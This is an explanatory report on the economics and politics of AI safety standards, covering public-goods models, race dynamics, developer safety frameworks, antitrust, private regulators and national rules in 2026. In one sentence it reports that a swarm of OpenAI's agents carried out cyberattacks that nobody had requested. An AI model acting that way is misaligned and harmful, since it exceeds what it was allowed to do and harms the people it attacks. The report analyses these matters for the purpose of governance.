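Safeguards against misuse can follow the weakest-link rule. Someone who wants help with a weapon, and can choose between three equally capable models, will use the one whose safeguards are easiest to bypass. More effort by the developer with the best safeguards would therefore achieve nothing. This applies only when the models are comparable, since a badly guarded model with little knowledge of biology may pose less risk than a well-guarded one with a lot.

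Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, for instance that a data centre is not training a forbidden model. A reliable method that revealed no commercial or military secrets could serve every government. Verification is a best-shot good because only one team has to invent such a method, so extra money should go to the leading team. But if nobody knows which approach will work, funding several teams improves the chance that one succeeds.

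Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision is milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and worse under the best-shot rule. To see why, suppose each unit of effort costs a state $1, and each unit of the good is worth $0.60 to each of three identical states. Under the sum rule, one more unit of effort is worth $1.80 to the group, but the state that pays for it gets back only $0.60, so no state contributes.

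Under the weakest-link rule, the total rises by one only if all three states each add a unit. That costs 3 and is worth 1.8, so the group is better off without the increase. If a unit of the good is worth 1.2 to each state instead, the increase benefits the group, and each state gains by contributing as long as the others do too. No state can free-ride, because one state's effort can't substitute for another's.

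If a best-shot good is also worth 1.2 a unit to each state, any one of the three would be willing to supply it alone. But a second effort adds nothing, so each would rather another state supplied it, and all three may wait.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the prediction that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Their experiments, in which players moved one after another, strongly confirmed it. Governments and AI companies face much higher stakes and often cannot see what the others have done, so the ranking may apply to them better than the amount of free-riding observed in the experiments.

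### When the weakest link will not move

With weakest-link goods, a state that raises its effort alone loses 1 and gains nothing, so all three can remain stuck at a low level even though each would willingly raise its effort if the others did. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) considers players who can fix in advance how their effort will respond to everyone else's. It shows that a player's best reply in a weakest-link game is to match the lowest effort. If every player can credibly promise to do this, each can raise its effort without fearing that the others won't follow.

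Under Mengesha's proposed Scenario Response Registry, developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would tell a public authority in advance what they would do in specified AI emergencies, and some could forfeit a bond if they failed to act. Companies may still prefer to keep their plans vague, because that gives them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

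Matching can also lower standards. Mengesha notes that Anthropic left itself room to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without such safeguards. In a pure weakest-link game this would be reasonable, since safeguards stronger than the weakest developer's protect nobody. But if each additional well-guarded model reduces the danger somewhat, lowering the safeguards makes everyone less safe.

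Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational Public Goods*, study this kind of intermediate case, which they call a "weaker-link" good. The smallest contribution matters most, but larger ones also help. They find that states can design self-enforcing institutions for such goods that leave every member better off. Most of their analysis assumes that states are identical, a considerable simplification for AI, where a few countries have nearly all the leading developers.

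A standard may not hold by itself when states value safety differently. If the government of the least guarded developer values an extra unit of safety at only 0.4, it will not spend 1 to provide it, whatever the others promise. The other two governments value that unit at 1.2 each, so they would together gain 2.4 if they covered the cost of 1. They could send engineers or share safeguards that have already worked elsewhere. This is often a better use of money than further improving their own developers' safeguards, but it may teach other governments that falling behind attracts help. Allies have long had similar arguments over who should pay for a common defence.

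Competition can also turn a weakest-link good back into a prisoner's dilemma. In the example where each unit is worth 1.2, a state gains 0.2 when everyone adds a unit and gets 0 when it alone refuses, so it has no reason to refuse. But if refusing also gives it a commercial lead worth 0.5, it gains more by refusing. A safety rule that is easy to keep among states that care only about the danger may become hard to keep once those states also compete for customers.

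### What states have done so far

*Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (von Ingersleben-Seip, 2023) finds that technical experts from rival states, including the United States and China, readily worked together on technical standards in transnational standards bodies. Governments were much less willing to cooperate on global ethical standards in international organisations.

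Von Ingersleben-Seip explains the pattern with three variables: the actors in an organisation, the issues it deals with, and the "games" members play when they try to set standards. A committee of engineers defining a technical term differs on all three from a meeting of diplomats discussing when a state may use AI to watch its citizens.

Fort cites the study to support the view that ISO and IEC have managed meaningful collaboration on technical standards. By 2024 their joint committee had published documents on AI terminology, assessing the robustness of neural networks, and managing risk. Governments have also agreed on some ethical texts. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, though the United States was not a member at the time. But the recommendation is not binding, and a government can endorse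 broad principles without accepting others' interpretation of them.

Later events mostly fit the pattern. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that the US and Chinese governments were not coordinating on AI regulation, standards or enforcement in 2026, although research cooperation had intensified. In March, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare their countries' rules for frontier models. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* reports that Microsoft, Google and Meta joined Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu in developing security standards for language models, covering problems such as data leaks and tampering. Competitors can therefore write a standard together, but it is much harder for them to keep to one that reduces their sales.

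The study's three variables are hard to separate because experts usually discuss technical issues in one kind of organisation and governments discuss ethics in another. The ITU is a partial test, since it does technical work but has the politics of a UN agency. Its case suggests that the actors matter as well as the subject. Von Ingersleben-Seip calls the empirical analysis preliminary, and it supports the general pattern better than it supports any one explanation.

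The line between technical and ethical standards is also blurred. A test for unfair treatment of job applicants, for example, needs a formula, and choosing the formula means deciding what counts as fair. *The Politics of International Standardization* (Bjørkholt, 2025) argues that the apparent neutrality of ISO's expert-written standards can hide the politics behind them. According to *European standardization in flux* (2026), the EU has strong reasons to leave the details of its AI rules to private standards bodies but finds those details too politically charged to give up control over them.

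### Free-riding or disagreement?

Von Ingersleben-Seip attributes the failure to agree on ethical standards partly to their being public goods, which governments would be tempted to leave others to produce. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) disagree in *Both Eyes Open*, arguing that von Ingersleben-Seip's own data show that countries wanted different ethical standards and were not free-riding on others' efforts to produce a common one.

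The two explanations predict different behaviour. A free-rider wants the standard to exist and hopes others will follow it. A government that objects to the values behind the standard would not want it even if someone else paid the whole cost, and may be unhappy to see its neighbours adopt it. Suppose each of two states gets a benefit of 3 from its own ethical rule, while sharing State A's rule would give 4 to A and 1 to B. Forcing B to accept A's rule through a penalty would then reduce their combined benefit from 6 to 5.

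Three groups of countries differ over transparency in ways that look more like disagreement than free-riding, since none of their approaches is simply a less demanding version of another. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, compared the three. The Pacific economies in APEC stress human authority over decisions, including deliberation before anyone deploys an AI system. The Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN stress telling citizens when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants people to be able to understand a system within their own cultural and regional frameworks.

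Fort would leave safety thresholds to like-minded governments but bring as many countries as possible into interface and networking standards. The advice on safety thresholds also makes more sense if values matter. If free-riding were the only obstacle, similar values would help much less, since allies can be just as tempted as rivals to leave the work to others.

Governments can sometimes settle a disagreement about values by bargaining over several issues at once. One government might accept stricter privacy rules, which it cares little about, in return for looser rules on labelling AI-generated text, which it cares about a great deal. Bova and colleagues say that clever framing of this kind might help, but otherwise expect the differences to persist.

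Large economies will probably avoid enforcing commitments that would disadvantage them against economic rivals or reduce their lead in a strategic field. A government may sincerely dislike a proposed rule and also hope to profit while others follow it, so its refusal to sign does not show which motive is stronger. Offering to cover the cost of compliance would be more informative, because a government that only wanted to save money should accept.

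## Why does competition lead AI developers to weaken shared safety standards?

A government may reject a common safety rule because it dislikes the values behind it. The leading AI developers have less reason to object, since they publish similar thresholds and warn of similar disasters, but each may still cut its own precautions to stay ahead of the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much precaution developers would keep in such a race.

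### How much safety a leader can afford

In one model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

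A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. Here *e* is how much the team dislikes losing. If *e* = 0, it does not care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can draw level by choosing *s* − *d*. By going a hair lower, the rival wins, for an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it concedes instead, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the rival gets *s*(1 − *e*). The rival is indifferent between racing and conceding when

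*s* − *d* = *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to *s* = *d*/*e*. If the leader is more careful than that, the rival does better by overtaking it. If the leader is less careful, it takes extra risks to win a race it was already winning. So its safety level is *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* comes to more than 1.

With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is only 0.3 when *e* = 1, which means a 70% chance of disaster. When *e* = 0.5, it is 0.6. A leader that tried for 0.8 in that case would lose, because the rival could win at a safety level of 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by conceding. The leader therefore cuts its precautions first because the rival could cut its own, even though the rival never has to.

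In practice, leads are short. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Developers can also strongly dislike losing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the need to stop authoritarian states from building AI first as one reason not to pause. In the model, this dislike of losing to those states is a high *e*, which makes a leader less safe.

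### More rivals and better information

Adding teams makes a close race more likely. If capabilities fall evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability, even its own | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
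| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 80% | 83% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 42% |

Knowing more about capabilities generally makes teams less safe, because a team that can see the race is close knows that a small cut in safety could decide it. However, teams that don't much mind losing can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own, if cutting corners matters far more than skill.

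This is a problem for common testing standards, since comparable scores show developers how close they are to their rivals. But detecting broken promises faster helps parties keep an agreement, and detection also requires information. A testing body could get some of both benefits by publishing whether each developer had taken the agreed precautions while keeping capability scores private. Developers would probably publish the scores anyway, because they help sell models.

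### When firms would cooperate

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. Every team dislikes every other team equally, knows capabilities either perfectly or not at all, and jumps straight to the equilibrium. Other omissions matter more for standards. The teams race once and the winner takes everything, whereas real developers sell competing AI systems and compete again every few months. Every precaution slows a team down, although in practice better security can protect a lead by preventing the theft of an AI system. The model also has no courts, customers or regulators, and the teams have no way to make an agreement.

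Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treated responsible development as a collective action problem. They argued that a firm is more likely to cooperate if it trusts others to do the same, gains more when everyone cooperates, and loses more when nobody does. A firm is also more likely to cooperate if it loses less by being the only one to cooperate and gains less by being the only one to defect.

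In the earlier case, each developer gets 3 if both comply with a safety rule and 2 if neither does. If only one complies, it gets 1 and its rival gets 2.5. Complying is the better choice only if a developer thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to comply. If customers or investors reduce the loss from complying alone, so that the lone complier gets 1.5 instead of 1, a likelihood of just over one half is enough. Firms that do not trust each other much could therefore still cooperate if somebody limited their potential losses.

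### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety frameworks allow them to weaken safeguards in response to competition. Anthropic can lower its safeguards if a rival does without them. Similarly, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase them. It also said it would announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

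Such clauses look reasonable when a second dangerous model adds little to the danger from the first, but every developer can make that argument. Suppose one badly guarded model creates a 10% chance of catastrophe in a year and each further one adds a percentage point. Five more developers could each truthfully say that they had added little, yet together they would raise the chance to 15%. Each company would also have a financial incentive to judge that a rival's safeguards are not comparable, because that finding would save it money.

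Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The new version dropped the promise to pause even if its rivals did not, and separately set out what the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

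By September, Anthropic was moving the other way. Puel (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had thought slowing down was impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies slowed. He changed his mind after AI began playing a larger part in building its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had requested. Puel writes that Anthropic's steps were the first any lab had promised to take without waiting for the others, but that they were modest.

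Two months later, Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build a better one, although Amodei, its CEO, thinks the whole industry should wait 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals.

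Anthropic's 14-day wait fits the race model fairly well, since a leader can give up part of its lead for safety, but not more than the lead is worth. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged that Anthropic was winning the race that autumn. This evidence covers only one company over a few months, and Anthropic calls the wait an experiment that it may lengthen. The delay also shows that a developer under heavy commercial pressure can slow down somewhat without a law or an agreement.

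### Liability, customers and recruits

The race model does not include liability for damages, but adding it makes the leader safer, partly by deterring its rival. If a developer that causes a disaster must also pay damages worth 0.5, then with a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to about 0.63. The rival would then have to race with a safety of about 0.33, which gives it a one-in-three chance of gaining 1 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.5. Its expected payoff would be about zero, so it would do no worse by conceding.

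But a company cannot lose more than it has. If a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. It would not pay $2 billion for a precaution that removed the risk entirely. Liability therefore works best for harms that a company could survive paying for. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls liability vital but insufficient on its own. Amodei also wants to keep liability, and would not let a company escape a lawsuit merely by showing that it had obeyed the safety law.

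Customers pay mainly for their own protection, so Amodei's hope that recruits can spread responsible practices matters more here. When candidates join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and admits that it works best for a company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

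Mowshowitz thinks the bargain is poor, because Anthropic's example draws others into both races and the "top" is still not nearly safe enough. He also worries that candidates will praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other employers about the practice's importance. Recruits may strongly influence practices they can see from outside, such as whether a company publishes its risk reports, but they cannot easily tell whether it has cut a week of testing.

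### Agreements between competitors

If no developer wants to slow down much alone, the obvious solution is to agree to slow down together. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, replied that companies did not need Washington's permission to slow down.

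That is true of a company acting alone, but it is much less clear for a group, because American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If four companies agree to hold back better products for three months, their customers may regard them as a cartel. A good motive is a weak defence. In 1978, a society of professional engineers told the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The court ruled against it, holding that such a defence rejected the principle of competition itself.

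Courts have reason to be suspicious of safety standards too. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused them immunity from antitrust law. Developers therefore run less legal risk when they share test methods than when they agree on release dates, although agreeing on dates would do more to slow the race.

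Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but that would give the largest companies a legal way to coordinate against smaller ones. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". A statute that imposed the delay directly would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with each other.

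The White House tried a weaker measure, a voluntary accord signed there on 29 September in which the labs agreed to police themselves. Two months later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

### Paying private regulators to stay alert

A government that wants to enforce a standard needs inspectors who understand the newest models, and it may struggle to hire them. Clark and Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019 to address this. The government would set safety targets and license private regulators, and every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators could have the power to fine companies, require audits or revoke licences. Because they would compete for clients, they would have a reason to invent better and cheaper tests.

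They may also have a reason to do bad ones. In the model of Bova and colleagues, a regulator can pay for the expertise to catch unsafe work or save the money and catch nothing. Companies see which it has chosen before they decide how careful to be. In the case of most interest, they develop safely only when the regulator has invested. The investment costs the regulator 1 for each company. If the government's payment is 3, the regulator ends up with the following for each company:

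| How the government pays | Regulator invests | Regulator does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat payment** | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 |
| **"Bounty": pays only for catching unsafe work** | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| **"Vigilant": pays unless the regulator missed unsafe work** | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 |

Only the payment for vigilance rewards a regulator for deterrence. The bounty looks like the most efficient use of public money because it pays only for results, but a good regulator deters companies from misbehaving and so has no violations to catch and collect on.

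The last row assumes that the government always finds out what a regulator missed. If it finds out only some of the time, a lazy regulator often gets paid too. With these numbers, the government must discover more than a third of the failures to make investment worthwhile for regulators. Bova and colleagues therefore want governments to maintain a strong ability to monitor AI themselves, so governments would still need to hire experts even if they used private regulators.

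Regulators may also catch a reckless company too late. In the model, a company that has to slow to half the speed of a careful rival still wins the race a third of the time. Tougher regulation also slows companies down even where the risk turns out to be low. Bova and colleagues therefore advise against very generous payments unless outsiders would bear much of the harm. They also assume a single government with the power to make every company hire a regulator. A developer that could move to a more lenient country, or sell from one, could easily avoid that requirement.

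### A request and a plan

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers wrote in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the letter. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the first count of signatures, and the total later reached 1,171.

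The signatories asked for the means to slow down, but did not say when anyone should use them. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the letter for creating "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. This can help when developers do not trust each other, because a developer may think its rivals are more likely to cooperate if it knows their senior scientists have signed. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

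Amodei's plan of 30 November is far more specific. He wants Congress to require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators working inside the company much the same access as employees. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. Federal law would mainly set a minimum, and states could go further.

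The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one faster. METR, a non-profit evaluator, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. As development speeds up, a fixed wait lengthens each development cycle by a larger proportion. If building a successor takes a year, a 75-day wait adds about a fifth to the cycle. If it takes 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle three and a half times as long, whereas Anthropic's 14-day wait would add less than half. The real slowdown would be smaller because developers could still use older models during the wait.

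Amodei's plan was received coolly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). However, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued the same day for their own shared limits, which would require labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He wrote that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

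Fixed costs do fall harder on small companies. A $10 million audit would take 0.02% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, and half at one with $20 million. Congress could remove much of this burden by exempting small developers, and Amodei is proposing rules for frontier companies. But an exemption would leave a gap. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and customise until few safeguards remain.

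Karpf agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but he objects to the industry policing itself, particularly under a plan from the leading company. A leading company might want strict rules because it fears the risks or because the rules would keep its competitors behind, and its support does not show which.

The details of a law would reveal more about a leading developer's motives for supporting it. As Sacks says, audits and risk assessments burden small companies most. But Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies only to a model that "advances the frontier", so a company that was catching up would not have to wait. If Congress wrote the longer wait the same way, it would mainly delay whichever developer was ahead, and a leader trying to protect its position would not ask for that.

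## Why do allied governments compete over AI rules and standards?

Allied governments depend on each other for security, so they have more reason than rival companies to pay for things that benefit them all. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explained in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* why even close allies supply too little of such things. They asked why NATO members kept failing to raise the forces they themselves had declared necessary, and why the largest members paid more than their share.

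### What an ally will pay for

Suppose three allies share a good, such as a set of reliable tests for dangerous AI models. *G* units of it are worth 6 ln *G* to the largest ally, 3 ln *G* to the second and 1 ln *G* to the smallest, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit is worth less than the last. Each unit costs its supplier 1. When the allies already have *G* units, a small increase is worth 6/*G* per unit to the largest ally, 3/*G* to the second and 1/*G* to the smallest.

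If each ally decides separately, the largest keeps supplying until 6/*G* falls to 1, at 6 units. Another unit is then worth only 0.5 to the second ally and 0.17 to the smallest, so neither supplies anything. But the three together value another unit at 10/*G*, which falls to 1 only at 10 units, so deciding separately leaves the alliance four units short.

Those four units would cost 4 and be worth about 5.1 to the three allies together. Even the largest would get only about 3.1 of that, so none will buy the units alone. Olson and Zeckhauser propose that allies share the cost of additional units in proportion to what each gains from them. If the largest pays 60%, the second 30% and the smallest 10%, all three want exactly 10 units.

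The smaller allies still have a reason to object. Every ally gains if the shares apply only to the last four units, but the two smaller allies lose if the shares apply to all ten, because they start paying for six units they used to get for free.

NATO's figures for 1964 broadly fit the theory. The United States spent 9% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7%. Across the 14 members, the size of an economy correlated moderately (0.49) with the share it spent. Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share (7.7%), but it was also fighting an independence movement in Angola.

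### Where the theory stops

Olson and Zeckhauser use Portugal to show that an ally supplies more when it also gets a private benefit. If the second ally in the example gained an extra 0.6 from each unit it supplied, it would keep supplying units until the total reached 7.5, and the largest ally would supply none. They drew the odd conclusion that allies who distrust each other may form a stronger alliance, because each keeps a bigger army in case they quarrel.

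This works for armies because Portugal's soldiers could also help defend NATO. It works less well for standards, where a country's private benefit often comes from having its own version adopted. If two countries write incompatible AI tests, the tests don't combine into one larger set, and a developer that sells in both countries has to pass both.

The theory also assumes that allies want each other to do well. Olson and Zeckhauser contrast allies with firms in a concentrated industry, where each firm gains if a competitor goes bankrupt. In AI, allied governments are in both positions. The United States would be weaker if France fell to a common enemy, but American developers would gain customers if the French developer Mistral failed. Governments that share an interest in safe AI therefore also compete for markets, investment and control of the technology.

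### Whose firms have to adapt

*Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) treats differing national product standards as one of the most important non-tariff barriers to trade, and international standards as a way to remove those barriers. But adopting a common standard requires some countries to change their own, and those that arrive late in the negotiations usually bear the cost of switching.

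Suppose the losing side's firms will have to spend $100 million on redesigning their products. Each government would then spend a lot to avoid losing. If each spends $40 million on experts and lobbying, the total cost of agreeing on a standard rises from $100 million to $180 million. Some of the extra money may improve the standard, since the experts also find mistakes.

A large economy does not guarantee a country influence over international standards. The political scientists Büthe and Mattli surveyed businesses in several countries and industries for their book *The New Global Rulers*, which covers ISO and IEC, the two organisations that produce 85% of international product standards. They found that a country's influence depended on whether its own standards bodies could supply information in time and present a single position. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011),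 their summary of the book in The Regulatory Review, describes standard-setting as political even though the participants talk in technical language.

Krasner thought that power decided the rules for international communications, but a strong state could often act alone in that field, while an ISO member has to win votes. Büthe and Mattli's finding implies that Europe, where national bodies are used to agreeing on a single standard, has an advantage over the United States, where many private organisations write competing ones. It also gives a government a reason to develop a national AI standard before its allies have agreed on anything.

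### Exporting rules through a large market

A government can also spread its rules without winning any vote. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the EU's success in getting foreign companies and governments to follow European rules. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) distinguish a de facto form, in which companies change the products they sell outside the EU, from a de jure form, in which other governments copy the law.

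The de facto form depends on the cost of keeping two versions of a product. Suppose a developer can meet European rules in Europe alone for €10 million, or everywhere for €30 million. If maintaining a separate version for the rest of the world costs €25 million, two versions cost €35 million and the developer will follow European rules everywhere. It will keep two versions if the separate one costs only €5 million, for a total of €15 million.

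If a rule requires a notice telling users that they are talking to a machine, developers can easily show it only to Europeans. Limiting a rule about how they train a model to one market is expensive, because it may require a second model. Siegmann and Anderljung thought both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the EU's AI rules, particularly among large American companies whose systems the EU calls high-risk. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* expected a more limited effect, since companies build many AI systems for one country or one customer and can adapt them locally.

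European officials have hoped that their rules would spread abroad. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, they deliberately adopted the logic of this "Brussels effect" when presenting their policies. If others adopt European rules, European firms need to adapt less abroad, and European regulators gain influence over companies based elsewhere.

But other countries may adopt EU rules without adopting the values behind them. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, point out that the EU modelled the AI Act on its product safety law, which is better suited to toys and machinery than to fundamental rights. A country that copied the Act could end up with the paperwork of European regulation but little of the protection that Europeans get from their courts and other laws.

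### Investment and dependence

Governments also relax their rules to attract developers' offices and data centres. This has a limited effect, because most AI rules depend on where a company sells rather than where it is based. A developer that moved from Paris to Tokyo would still have to follow the AI Act for any model it offered in the EU. Companies also need electricity, capital and skilled staff when they choose a location. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco, although California has had a binding law on frontier developers since January 2026. But ministers who believe that strict rules drive companies away will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

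The last motive is fear of relying on one ally. A hospital system or an army that depends on another country's models is exposed if that country raises prices, changes the terms or cuts off access. American restrictions on allied access between June and October 2026 showed this risk. Bjørkholt argues that work on ISO standards can be a way to achieve technological sovereignty, the ability to make and control important technology oneself.

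Governments can use standards in opposite ways to reduce dependence on foreign AI suppliers. A shared interface lets a government replace an American model with a French or Korean one fairly cheaply, so a country worried about dependence should want common interoperability standards. A special national requirement shelters local suppliers from foreign competition and gives them time to grow, but it also divides the market and may leave the country dependent on a weak domestic supplier.

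### Four rulebooks in late 2026

The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan all say that they want safe and innovative AI, but they have chosen very different rules for the companies that build the most capable models:

| | Main approach | What frontier developers must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Voluntary federal framework, binding state laws | Publish safety frameworks and report incidents in some states | State fines |
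| **EU** | One general AI law | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| **Britain** | Existing regulators, each in its own field | Follow existing law; government tests are voluntary | Those in existing law |
| **Japan** | A law to promote AI | Cooperate with government policy | No fines |

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But an October analysis in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice, because officials had used other powers to hold models back. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Allies would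 find it hard to adopt the framework as a standard, or accept it as equivalent to their own standards, without knowing what it requires.

American states are more open about their demands. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Paypers, a trade publication, said in November that from January 2027 New York would require incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July that Illinois would also require annual independent audits from 2028. A British company that sells a frontier model across the United States could therefore have to follow several sets of state rules.

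The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The next level, high risk, includes software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most powerful models.

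In 2026 the EU revised its AI Act for the first time, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the rules for standalone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and that the deadline for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved to August 2028. Transparency rules still took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models the same day, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

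The revision simplified the Act's duties for smaller organisations but also banned AI that makes intimate deepfakes or images of child abuse, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the European research project ALFIE. This ninth ban applies from December 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. The duties for high-risk systems remain, so companies that were preparing for 2026 now have to prepare for 2027.

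Britain decided in a 2023 white paper to have existing regulators apply five general principles to AI, including safety, fairness and transparency. For instance, the medicines regulator covers medical AI, and the data protection authority covers personal data. The government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but had not brought a bill to Parliament by the end of 2025. Its AI Security Institute tests models that developers agree to share.

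Japan passed its AI law in May 2025. The law calls for companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful uses and give advice, but it contains no fines. The government said it wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Companies there may still follow official guidance closely, because a Japanese firm can lose a lot of business after a public rebuke from a ministry.

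The four do not rank neatly from strict to lenient. The EU has the heaviest fines, but it gives developers a published law and several years' notice. American federal policy looks less strict, but developers may find it harder to predict.

### Tariffs against digital rules

The United States has used trade threats to try to change European digital rules. The main target is the Digital Markets Act, which stops the largest online platforms from favouring their own services and is separate from the AI Act. The US government also objects to national taxes on digital services. American officials regard these measures as discriminatory because they fall mostly on American companies. European officials reply that the measures apply to any company above a certain size, and that the largest platforms happen to be American.

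In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened to use "every tool at its disposal". Fortune (2025) reported that this could mean fees on European services such as Spotify. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that the office also named Mistral AI among the companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market. Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer, could therefore have lost its American customers over a dispute about shops and search engines.

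Some of the argument in Washington is about the Brussels effect itself. In June 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, published *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*. It warns that other countries are copying the EU's Digital Markets Act, which could multiply the damage to American firms. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government retaliate against foreign practices that it judges unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. ITIF wanted the government to use the threat of a Section 301 case as a bargaining tool without starting a wider trade war, and noted that the US and EU had begun talks on the Digital Markets Act in April.

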